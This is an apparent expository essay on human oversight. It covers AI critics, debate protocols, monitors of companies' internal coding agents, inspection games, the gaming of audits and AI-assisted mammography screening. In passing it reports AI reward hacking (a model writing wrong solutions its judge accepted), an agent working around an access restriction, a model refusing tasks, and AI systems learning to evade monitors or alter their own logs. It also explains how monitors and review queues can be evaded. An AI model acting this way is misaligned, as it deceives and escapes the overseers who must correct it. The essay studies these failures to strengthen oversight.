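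Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The model supports saving human attention for a few such decisions. These users also have advantages over the testers, because they know which systems are theirs and will suffer the consequences of a mistake. None of these experiments measured how much that improves recognition.

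## AI critics, debaters and monitors that direct human attention

Even a reviewer with only a few important cases to check may be unable to read any of them in full, because a single change to a company's software can run to thousands of lines. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. In several of these methods, one AI system points out which part of another's work a person should read. These are therefore selection methods, although researchers usually present them as help with judging. Here, reach (*s*) is the share of flaws that the AI points out, and recognition (*v*) is the chance that the person accepts a real flaw once the AI has pointed it out.

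### Critics that point to suspected flaws

A *critic* is an AI model that reads a piece of work and lists its apparent flaws. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and expected raters to miss more flaws as the answers became harder to judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore built a critic called CriticGPT. To test it on known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

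CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer lists of criticisms were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented or trivial ones. OpenAI could adjust the length of the lists, much as an overseer can lower a monitor's threshold, which catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most.

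Having some contractors revise CriticGPT's comments improved the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs. These contractors could keep, edit or delete the comments, or add their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. But they added comments less often than they kept or deleted them. They mainly verified CriticGPT's list, so a bug it missed probably had little chance of entering the review.

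OpenAI also used CriticGPT to choose which cases to recheck, by running it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT contributed to this fourfold difference both by picking answers that were more likely to be flawed and by showing contractors where to look. Some contractors may also have accepted mistaken criticisms. To measure the effect of selection alone, OpenAI would have had to give contractors the same answers without the critiques.

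People often fail to act on the errors they notice in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 51% of the planted false positives, 40% of the planted false negatives and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. Experts therefore appear much better at recognizing errors if we count their disagreements rather than their revised ratings.

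Results were better in a legal task where the AI supplied citations. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, so no opposing party points out defects in the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with AI help worked 24% to 34% faster. They were more often right when they rejected a filing, and there was no evidence that they missed more defective ones. Citations may have helped because reviewers could look up the passage instead of trusting the AI's conclusion.

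A flag can also lead an expert to the right passage for the wrong reason. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert credited an AI as the only reviewer to question a contradiction about a protective coating, but another thought an AI had objected to a method's accuracy when the real weakness was the lack of evidence that the method saved computing power. A reviewer who can only confirm or dismiss a flag cannot record that it identified the right passage but the wrong problem.

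Whether a critic helps also depends on how its skill compares with the judge's. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this drop in checking resembles automation bias in people. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same is true of human judges, they could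 do much less reading.

Critics may be more useful during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, while a weaker AI model judged which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was rewarded for convincing it that solutions were wrong. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer key decided the rewards. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because the judge favoured length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every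 time.

### How a debate narrows an argument to one step

In *debate*, the criticized system can reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in short statements before a human judge, who picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained only to win. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

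In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", two programs competed to convince a weak image classifier by choosing which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal. With six pixels revealed, the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A debate can settle a large claim with a single check. For example, eight invoices add up to €305, but Alice, one of the AI debaters, claims the total is €325. The judge can add two numbers and open one invoice. In each round, Alice splits the disputed total into two parts that add up to it, and her opponent, Bob, names the part he thinks is wrong. Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to count prime numbers.

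| Claim in dispute | Alice's breakdown | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1–8 total €325 | 1–4: €160; 5–8: €165 | 5–8 |
| Invoices 5–8 total €165 | 5–6: €70; 7–8: €95 | 7–8 |
| Invoices 7–8 total €95 | 7: €65; 8: €30 | 7 |

The judge opens invoice 7, finds that it is for €45 and rules for Bob. One check is enough because whenever Alice splits a false total into two parts, at least one part must also be false, so Bob can keep challenging a false part until a single invoice is left. If Alice had told the truth, every part would have been correct, and any challenge from Bob would have ended at an invoice that matched her figure. The debate needs 10 rounds for 1,024 invoices and 20 for about a million.

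In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for any calculation made up of simple logical steps. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For *m* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or yes-or-no values. For a million steps, about 20 bits identify the step Bob disputes, and three more give its two inputs and its result.

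Bob does the selecting, and even a small error rate compounds over the rounds. If he named the false half 90% of the time in each round, a ten-round debate would reach the false invoice only 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the judge then recognised the error 90% of the time, the debate would catch about 31% of false totals.

The judge's mistakes matter just as much, because the judge's ruling on the last step decides the whole debate. Some final checks are easy, such as opening an invoice, but Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference, which the judge must check by logic alone without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people can do this reliably,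 and they worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. A judge's average accuracy may not predict how well they judge a debate, since debaters can steer towards the steps that this judge finds hardest.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob could find the wrong invoice because he could add up the others. But sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw, and neither can locate it. For example, a fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its divisors. Alice can still claim that the number is prime, split the smaller numbers into ranges and assert that no range contains a divisor. At least one of her assertions is false, but Bob can only guess which. This *obfuscated arguments problem* has appeared in earlier experiments as well as in theory.

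*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that part until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains the difference between Bob's probability and the truth if she named the right direction, and loses it otherwise. The full protocol also scores the earlier rounds by whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with one another.

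Take a claim with eight parts, all of which must be true, and suppose both debaters know that one is false but not which. In an ordinary debate, Bob has a one in eight chance of challenging the right part. In the new protocol, he gives each part a 7/8 chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that his figure is too low, she gains 1/8 when the part is true and loses 7/8 when it is false. On average she gains

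(7/8 × 1/8) − (1/8 × 7/8) = 0.

Bob can rate the main claim as almost certainly false because he knows that one of its parts is false. Alice also earns a reward at the start if her answer agrees with his estimate, so she does better by admitting that the claim is false.

The drawback is that Bob can use the same method to cast doubt on a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion:

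chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × chance that any given part is wrong.

When a conclusion needs all eight parts to be true, *ρ* is 8, so a 5% doubt about each part can create a 40% doubt about the whole. An argument that combines many pieces of evidence can be more stable. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, *ρ* is 4 for the claim that most studies support it, and the same 5% doubt creates at most a 20% doubt. When Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false claims.

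The guarantee is still far from practical use. Bob's computing effort may grow with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each round. For eight parts, that factor is about 17 million. Three of the coauthors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in the first version of the main theorem.

### Debates before human judges

We can learn little from these proofs about how well people judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a later protocol and, like its predecessors, simplifies human judgment to an *oracle*, a function that returns a fixed answer to every question. Real judges change their minds, and a good speaker can persuade them of something false.

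In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from AI systems. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debates between two AI systems raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most damage when it argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of whom kept it. A reviewer who reads a persuasive explanation of a mistaken flag, with no opposing argument, is in a similar position.

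In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose between two statements, took part in one of several procedures, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

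About half of the rise from 41.3% could have come from the debate merely confusing people, because guessing would have given 50%. The two groups ended nine points apart, a gap that could easily be chance with roughly 100 people in each. Together with the COVID-19 study, the result still favours debate over a single adviser, but judges who are right 58% of the time would be weak overseers.

Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall, but they made up only 27.6% of the sample. An overseer could use such ratings to decide which verdicts to check again.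 Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 did better with it, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do slightly worse.

Debate may help mainly by finding evidence. Elasky and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, its advantage over a single adviser was larger when only the debaters could read the text than when the judge could read it too. A person reviewing a million-word transcript is closer to the judge who couldn't read the text. Debate may therefore be more useful for long agent transcripts than for short factual questions, but none of these experiments tested that.

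### Monitors on companies' own agents

AI companies use monitors to choose which of their own agents' transcripts people read. OpenAI's system reviews each coding agent session within 30 minutes after it ends, rates the severity of anything suspicious and alerts staff, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By March 2026, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review, and no real session triggered an alert at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

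The monitor raised about seven alerts a day, or at most one for every 20,000 sessions if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. A small team could read those carefully. One useful alert showed that OpenAI's own instructions had encouraged an agent to work around an access restriction, and OpenAI rewrote them. But the small number of alerts could mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work.

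OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported independently. Employees probably notice the obvious incidents rather than a representative set, so this is limited evidence that the monitor catches everything. For example, suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. If employees reported only ten of the obvious ones, and the monitor flagged all 20 obvious ones and eight subtle ones, the monitor would match every employee report but catch only 28% of incidents.

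A small number of reports would be weak evidence even if employees noticed incidents at random. A monitor that caught only 74% of incidents would still match all ten of ten reports about 5% of the time. Employees are also less likely to notice what an agent does while nobody is using it.

GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, reviewed what companies had published about such systems in 2026. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything, and that this was not enough for outsiders to judge how well either company's whole pipeline works. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, both companies test their monitors with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then pass its later filters and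 reach a person.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. If a company monitors 99.9% of sessions, its monitor flags 90% of attacks, its filters pass on half of those and its reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks they see, then

share of attacks caught = 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 36%.

Reach is 45% and recognition is 80%. If the company published only the monitor's 90% figure, its oversight would look two and a half times as effective as it is.

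GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of AI output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. If the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, outsiders could use these figures to estimate separately how often attacks reach reviewers and how often reviewers recognize them. *AI control* researchers study how to combine monitors with limited human review so that oversight works even if an AI system tries to defeat it.

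People can also decide what the machine should look for. The UK AI Security Institute did this with 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noted anything odd, then used keyword searches and AI scans to find out how common those oddities were. One model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor measure of its ability. Staff counted these refusals only after a reader had noticed them. Problems absent from the sample could still go uncounted, and the Institute acknowledges that a better sampling procedure would have let it set bounds on how common such problems were.

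## How each placement can be gamed

The calculations so far are mostly based on a fixed number of violations. But a firm that expects an audit can change its accounts, and an official who expects an inspection can find another way to steal. Oversight can therefore deter some violations, while others can go undetected because the people under review have learned how it works.

### When a violation stops paying

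Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. Suppose a violator gains *g* if nobody catches them and loses *f* if somebody does. An inspection takes place with probability *q*, and the inspector recognises a violation with probability *v*. The chance of getting caught is *q* × *v*, so a violation earns on average

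(1 − *qv*) × *g* − *qv* × *f*.

Complying earns nothing. Breaking the rule therefore stops paying when this average is zero or less, which means

*qv* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *f*).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for countries that have signed an arms control treaty.

If *g* is 1 and *f* is 9, the chance of getting caught must be at least 10%. Inspectors who never miss a violation need to check one case in ten, and inspectors who miss half need to check one in five. If *v* is below 10%, even checking every case would not deter anyone, so better selection cannot make up for the weak verification. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With these values of *g* and *f*, reviewers like them would have to check 74% of cases to deter an attacker, and once approval fatigue had cut their refusals to 5%, no rate of checking would be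 enough.

A heavier penalty can compensate for missed violations. With *f* at 19, inspectors who miss half would again need to check only one case in ten. Wrongful penalties make complying less attractive, so inspectors have to check more. If *f* is 9 and these inspectors also penalise a fifth of the innocent people they check, an inspected violator loses 5 on average (half of *g* + *f*) and an inspected innocent person loses 1.8. The difference, 3.2, multiplied by *q* must be at least 1, so inspectors need to check 31% of cases instead of 20%. If they penalised everyone they checked, they would have to check every case.

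All this assumes that inspectors keep to their chosen rate. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes what happens when inspectors also follow their own interests. An inspection costs them *k*, and catching a violator earns them *r*. When few people break the rule, inspections don't repay their cost, so inspectors inspect less and violations rise again. The two sides balance when a share *k* ÷ *r* of people break the rule. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch earns 5, that share is 20%. Raising the penalty reduces how often inspectors inspect but leaves the share of violators unchanged.

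The size of the penalty matters again in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, where a limited number of people copy their more successful peers. Crime tended to disappear when penalties were either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and moderate penalties worked worst. This pattern comes from a simple model of imitation, so it is a poor basis for setting fines.

Inspectors can also avoid the problem by committing in advance to how strictly they will check. Avenhaus shows that announcing this credibly can induce the other side to comply. The agency then has to keep inspecting even when it finds almost nothing, since the inspections may be why there is so little to find.

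A fixed number of inspections can also be gamed, because the other side can count them. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out how to spread a few visits over a longer period. With one visit in four weeks and a penalty equal to the gain from breaking the rule, the inspector should visit in the first week with probability 1/5. If no visit has happened yet, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second week, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the other side complies until the visit and can then break the rule safely. Deciding each week independently whether to visit would remove the safe period, because a visit this week would not make one next week less likely.

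### Staying out of the queue

Spain's tax authority has a unit that monitors firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Firms on either side of the threshold face the same tax rates and reporting rules, but the unit has more auditors per firm and more experienced ones. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch just below the threshold to avoid this closer attention.

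In their 2015 working paper, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used the accounts of Spanish firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how many firms would have reported each level of revenue without the line. They then compared these estimates with the actual numbers. Firms near the line reported about €94,000 less on average, or 1.6% of their revenue. This average includes firms that did not respond to the line. Those that did respond reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less.

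Firms below the line reported higher spending on materials and lower wages, relative to revenue, than firms above it. Overstating materials reduces a firm's profit tax and value-added tax, and understating wages reduces its payroll tax. The pattern does not prove evasion by any particular firm, but it is hard to explain if firms stayed below the line only by producing less, which would not be evasion. Firms also showed no sign of bunching below another revenue line that would have cut their profit tax rate by five percentage points, so they apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about getting the lower rate.

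Firms could respond so precisely because the line was public and they reported their own revenue. The sudden change in audit risk at the line also made a small lie worthwhile. Suppose the chance of an audit jumps from 5% to 20% at €6 million. A firm with revenue of €6.1 million can lower its chance by 15 percentage points if it hides €100,000. If the chance instead rose steadily from 5% at €3 million to 20% at €9 million, hiding the same amount would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

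Violators can also split their activity into pieces that each look too small to matter. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention anecdotal evidence that some Spanish firms divided themselves into several companies to stay below the threshold. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar change in Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign. The people behind it had run a single high-volume operation, and after years of removals they added a series of smaller, distinct campaigns. Meta attributes the change to the removals, although it can only infer their motives.

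Selection can be predictable even without a written rule. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors. In Avenhaus's model of fare dodging, fines should cover the full cost, and Munich was checking passengers at close to the rate the model recommends. According to Avenhaus, one reason for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise inspectors in time to avoid them. The most frequent dodgers therefore escape, while inspectors still fine passengers who are easier to catch.

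The same problem affects the monitor in the worked example, which flags 80% of harmful actions. If reviewers recognise 90% of those, a violator who can't tell which actions the monitor will flag has a 72% chance of getting caught. Someone who knows of a kind of violation that it never flags can commit it with no chance of getting caught. To deter such a person, the condition *qv* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *f*) has to hold for the violation they consider safest, not just on average.

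Random reviews set a minimum chance of catching each violation, but that minimum is low. If the company used all 500 of its reviews on random actions, each violation would have a 0.45% chance of being caught. That would deter only people who stood to lose at least 221 times what they could gain.

AI systems can learn to evade a monitor without planning to. If developers train a model against a monitor, training may reward violations that the monitor misses, much as Google's model learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted.

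### A certain audit, and what it missed

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when selection is as complete as possible. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants of around $8,800. The national audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some of the villages and had officials there told, before construction began, that an audit was certain.

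Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears in honest construction. A village's missing spending was the difference between what it claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost.

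Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected one. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction were eight or nine percentage points, but one was 4.8 and could be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterward, which suggests that theft fell because of the threat of an audit rather than corrections during the work.

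Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily expense ledger properly, for example, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Such findings were rarely strong enough to support a prosecution. In terms of the inspection game, *q* was 1, but the chance that an inspection led to a penalty was much lower.

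Villages with better paperwork scores from the auditors also had less money missing according to the engineers, so the auditors weren't simply corrupt or careless. But untidy records only suggest theft, and an official can blame them on inexperience. Since prosecution was unlikely, much of the threat came from the public meeting where auditors read out their results. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. These village heads had more to lose, which raises *f*.

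Officials also hid theft where an audit was least likely to expose it. Even in villages that did not expect an audit, reported prices were accurate, and almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities. An outsider can check the price of gravel by phone but has to dig into the road to measure how much was used.

The promise of an audit may have pushed some officials toward favours that auditors did not look for. In villages promised an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had someone in paid work on the road. Olken considers favouritism a more likely explanation than officials trusting their relatives to work harder, partly because relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but calls the evidence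 suggestive.

Olken also tested oversight in which villagers decided what to raise. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost. A worker who attends a meeting may recover their own pay, but everyone shares the benefit of a thicker layer of gravel. An official can exploit this by stealing from what the whole village shares, so that no single villager loses enough to complain.

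The comment forms worked only when officials could not choose who received them. When schools sent the forms home with children, missing spending fell by about 5 to 9 points, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall, yet the comments were more favourable. Olken concludes that the heads gave the forms to people who were likely to approve of the project.

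Adding one kind of oversight to another may also help less than expected. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but had no effect where one was. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect an auditor to do it. If so, multiplying the separate miss rates of two checks would overstate how well they work together.

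### False reports and the reviewer's attention

People can also exploit verification by getting a reviewer to punish someone innocent. Meta uses the term *mass reporting* for coordinated abuse of its reporting tools to get accounts or posts wrongly removed, usually to silence someone. Mass reporters want their target in the review queue and rely on the reviewer to make a mistake.

Meta announced its first removal of a mass-reporting network in December 2021. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes people in Vietnam who filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. They mostly used real accounts and duplicates of those accounts, so a reviewer could not dismiss the complaints as the work of bots. According to Radio Free Asia, the Vietnamese government falsely said that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state"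 elements.

Some of the operators also manufactured evidence by creating fake accounts in their targets' names and then reporting the real accounts as fake, according to Meta's full report, which Hack Liberty quotes. A reviewer comparing two similar profiles may have little evidence except the complaint. Meta's automated systems caught some of the fake accounts, but they could not undo a wrong decision a reviewer had already made.

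JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports that people linked to Bolivia's government and its party combined mass reporting with fake accounts, using Facebook's moderation tools to suppress opposition figures. Smaller groups can do the same without government backing. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who report posts, one participant recalled "trolls" on platforms such as Reddit joining forces to get accounts suspended because they felt the account holders didn't belong.

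The scale of mass reporting is unclear. Meta's *Security* page lists more than 200 networks removed since 2017, but this total also includes influence operations, espionage and harassment. Meta's August 2026 report covers five kinds of threat, but not mass reporting. It may have become rarer, Meta may handle it elsewhere, or people may have learned to hide it better.

Repeated reports can succeed even if each review is careful. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 2% of complaints about harmless posts. If every complaint about a post led to a fresh, independent review, 100 complaints would get it removed 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). Meta prevents this by applying its first decision to later legal notices about the same post. But someone who reports 100 different posts by the same person still gets 100 chances to have one wrongly removed.

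False reports can also protect real violations by taking up reviewers' time. Suppose a team can review 500 reports a day and normally receives 500. If a group adds 1,500 false ones and the team picks at random, only a quarter of the ordinary reports get reviewed. Recognition may be as good as before, but reach falls by three quarters. If reviewers hurry to get through more of the queue, recognition will probably fall too.

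Flooding the review queue helps violators if unreviewed actions go ahead by default, but it can halt legitimate work if those actions stay blocked. The right default depends on which outcome does more damage, and it may need to differ between a routine file edit and a change to a hospital's records.

### Which defence protects which step

People who game selection usually leave less evidence than people who game verification. A firm that keeps its revenue below the audit threshold is never audited, so there is no decision for anyone to recheck. A reviewer who wrongly clears a case leaves a record, and a second reviewer can reopen the case. This is a reason to use some reviews on cases outside the usual queue, even if reviewers also make mistakes on cases inside it.

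Human and automated selectors have different weaknesses. Nobody can bribe a written rule, but everyone who learns it can avoid it at the same time. An inspector's hunches are harder to predict, but a bribe, a threat or a friendship can influence them. Random draws avoid both problems as long as nobody can predict or tamper with them, which rules out having an AI model pick cases by their identifiers.

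| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Secret random draws | Learning which cases will escape review | Deceiving or overloading the reviewer |
| Rotating inspectors and reviewers | Corruption that depends on a long relationship | Avoiding a rule that stays the same |
| Workload limits | Wearing reviewers down | Crowding real violations out of the queue |
| Independent evidence | Misleading the reviewer with false records | Keeping the case out of the queue |

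When cases are drawn at random, publishing the rate of checks can help, because people need to know that checks are frequent enough to make a violation not worth the risk. The overseer should hide only which cases were drawn, until it is too late to change them. A village official who learns on Monday that engineers will dig at a certain spot on Friday can add gravel there.

Olken's experiment ran only once, and officials who meet the same auditor every year may learn how to bribe them, so Olken suggests rotating auditors. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Rotation also makes human selection worse where it depends on local knowledge, because a newly arrived inspector won't know which kitchens struggle on match days. Rotating the person who decides on penalties more often than the person who suggests cases might preserve some of that knowledge.

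Workload limits protect recognition only if reviewers don't lose the excess cases. An overseer can set aside part of each day's reviews for cases drawn at random from everything waiting. A flood of cases would then lower each case's chance of review, but not to zero. Grouping complaints about the same post into one case would also stop a campaign from using up hundreds of reviews. Neither measure has a drawback as obvious as the expense of hiring more reviewers, but grouping can hide a new and better-founded complaint among the false ones.

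Of the four defences, independent evidence raises *v* the most. Olken's engineers could measure theft that the auditors could not prove, because the village officials who wrote the receipts had no control over what was in the ground. The Spanish results also suggest that outside records make reviewers more effective. Bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose business customers keep records of their purchases, than among shops and restaurants. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez infer that firms fear extra auditors more when those auditors have outside records to check.

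Such evidence can be expensive, but an overseer doesn't need it for every case. Olken's audits cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken thinks auditing fewer villages might be even better value, if a moderate risk of an audit deters almost as much theft as a guaranteed audit. An overseer could collect independent evidence for a random share of cases, as long as the people under review can't tell which cases those are.

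The people who oversee an AI system can themselves be targeted. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard computer security method to list the ways an attacker could undermine them. Attackers might overload the systems that reviewers use, corrupt the information they receive, steal their login details, or bribe or threaten them. The paper includes the overseen AI system among the possible attackers. It doesn't measure how likely any of these risks are.

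The most general precaution is to keep an AI system from controlling the evidence against it. An agent that can alter its own logs or write the only summary a reviewer sees can hide what it did. Companies can store those records where the agent can't change them, and keep the controls for stopping the agent out of its reach.

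## Changing the order: who judges first and who checks whom

A person and a machine can judge the same case in turn, giving each a chance to correct the other. The best measurements of how their order matters come from breast cancer screening. Studies have included hundreds of thousands of women, and researchers can count many of the missed cancers because they cause symptoms within a few years.

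In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, colleagues may discuss the scan before deciding whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Radiologists are scarce and nearly all scans are normal, so hospitals want software to do part of the work.

### Where the software's opinion enters

In *triage*, AI software gives each scan a risk score before anyone reads it, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read the scan. Software can also mark suspicious areas on the image during the reading. Or the radiologist can decide first, and the software flags the scan only if it rates it as highly suspicious and the radiologist has called it normal.

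A score or mark shown before the radiologist reaches a first verdict can sway that verdict in either direction. An objection shown afterward can't influence the first verdict, but it can only prevent missed cancers, because it never appears when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman.

Hospitals can also hide the software's results from radiologists until they have finished reading a scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results. Scans with a high AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

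A second look may need better evidence than the first. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. When radiologists re-examined the original mammograms, they found visible signs of cancer in only 37. The ScreenTrustMRI trial used MRI for the second look, with AI selecting women who had normal mammograms but a high risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than fivefold lower among those who had an MRI.

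### A randomised trial and an observational study

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI both to triage scans and to mark them. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, in the AI-supported group, one radiologist read scans the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. They first read each image without the AI's marks, then looked again with the marks if the score was 8 or higher.

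*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which tested software that could object after a radiologist had judged a scan. The software tagged scans that looked clearly normal and had a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious scan normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. PRAIM was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software.

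| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided which scans got AI support | Chance | The radiologists |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI / without | 20.9 / 19.4 | 37.4 / 38.3 (adjusted) |
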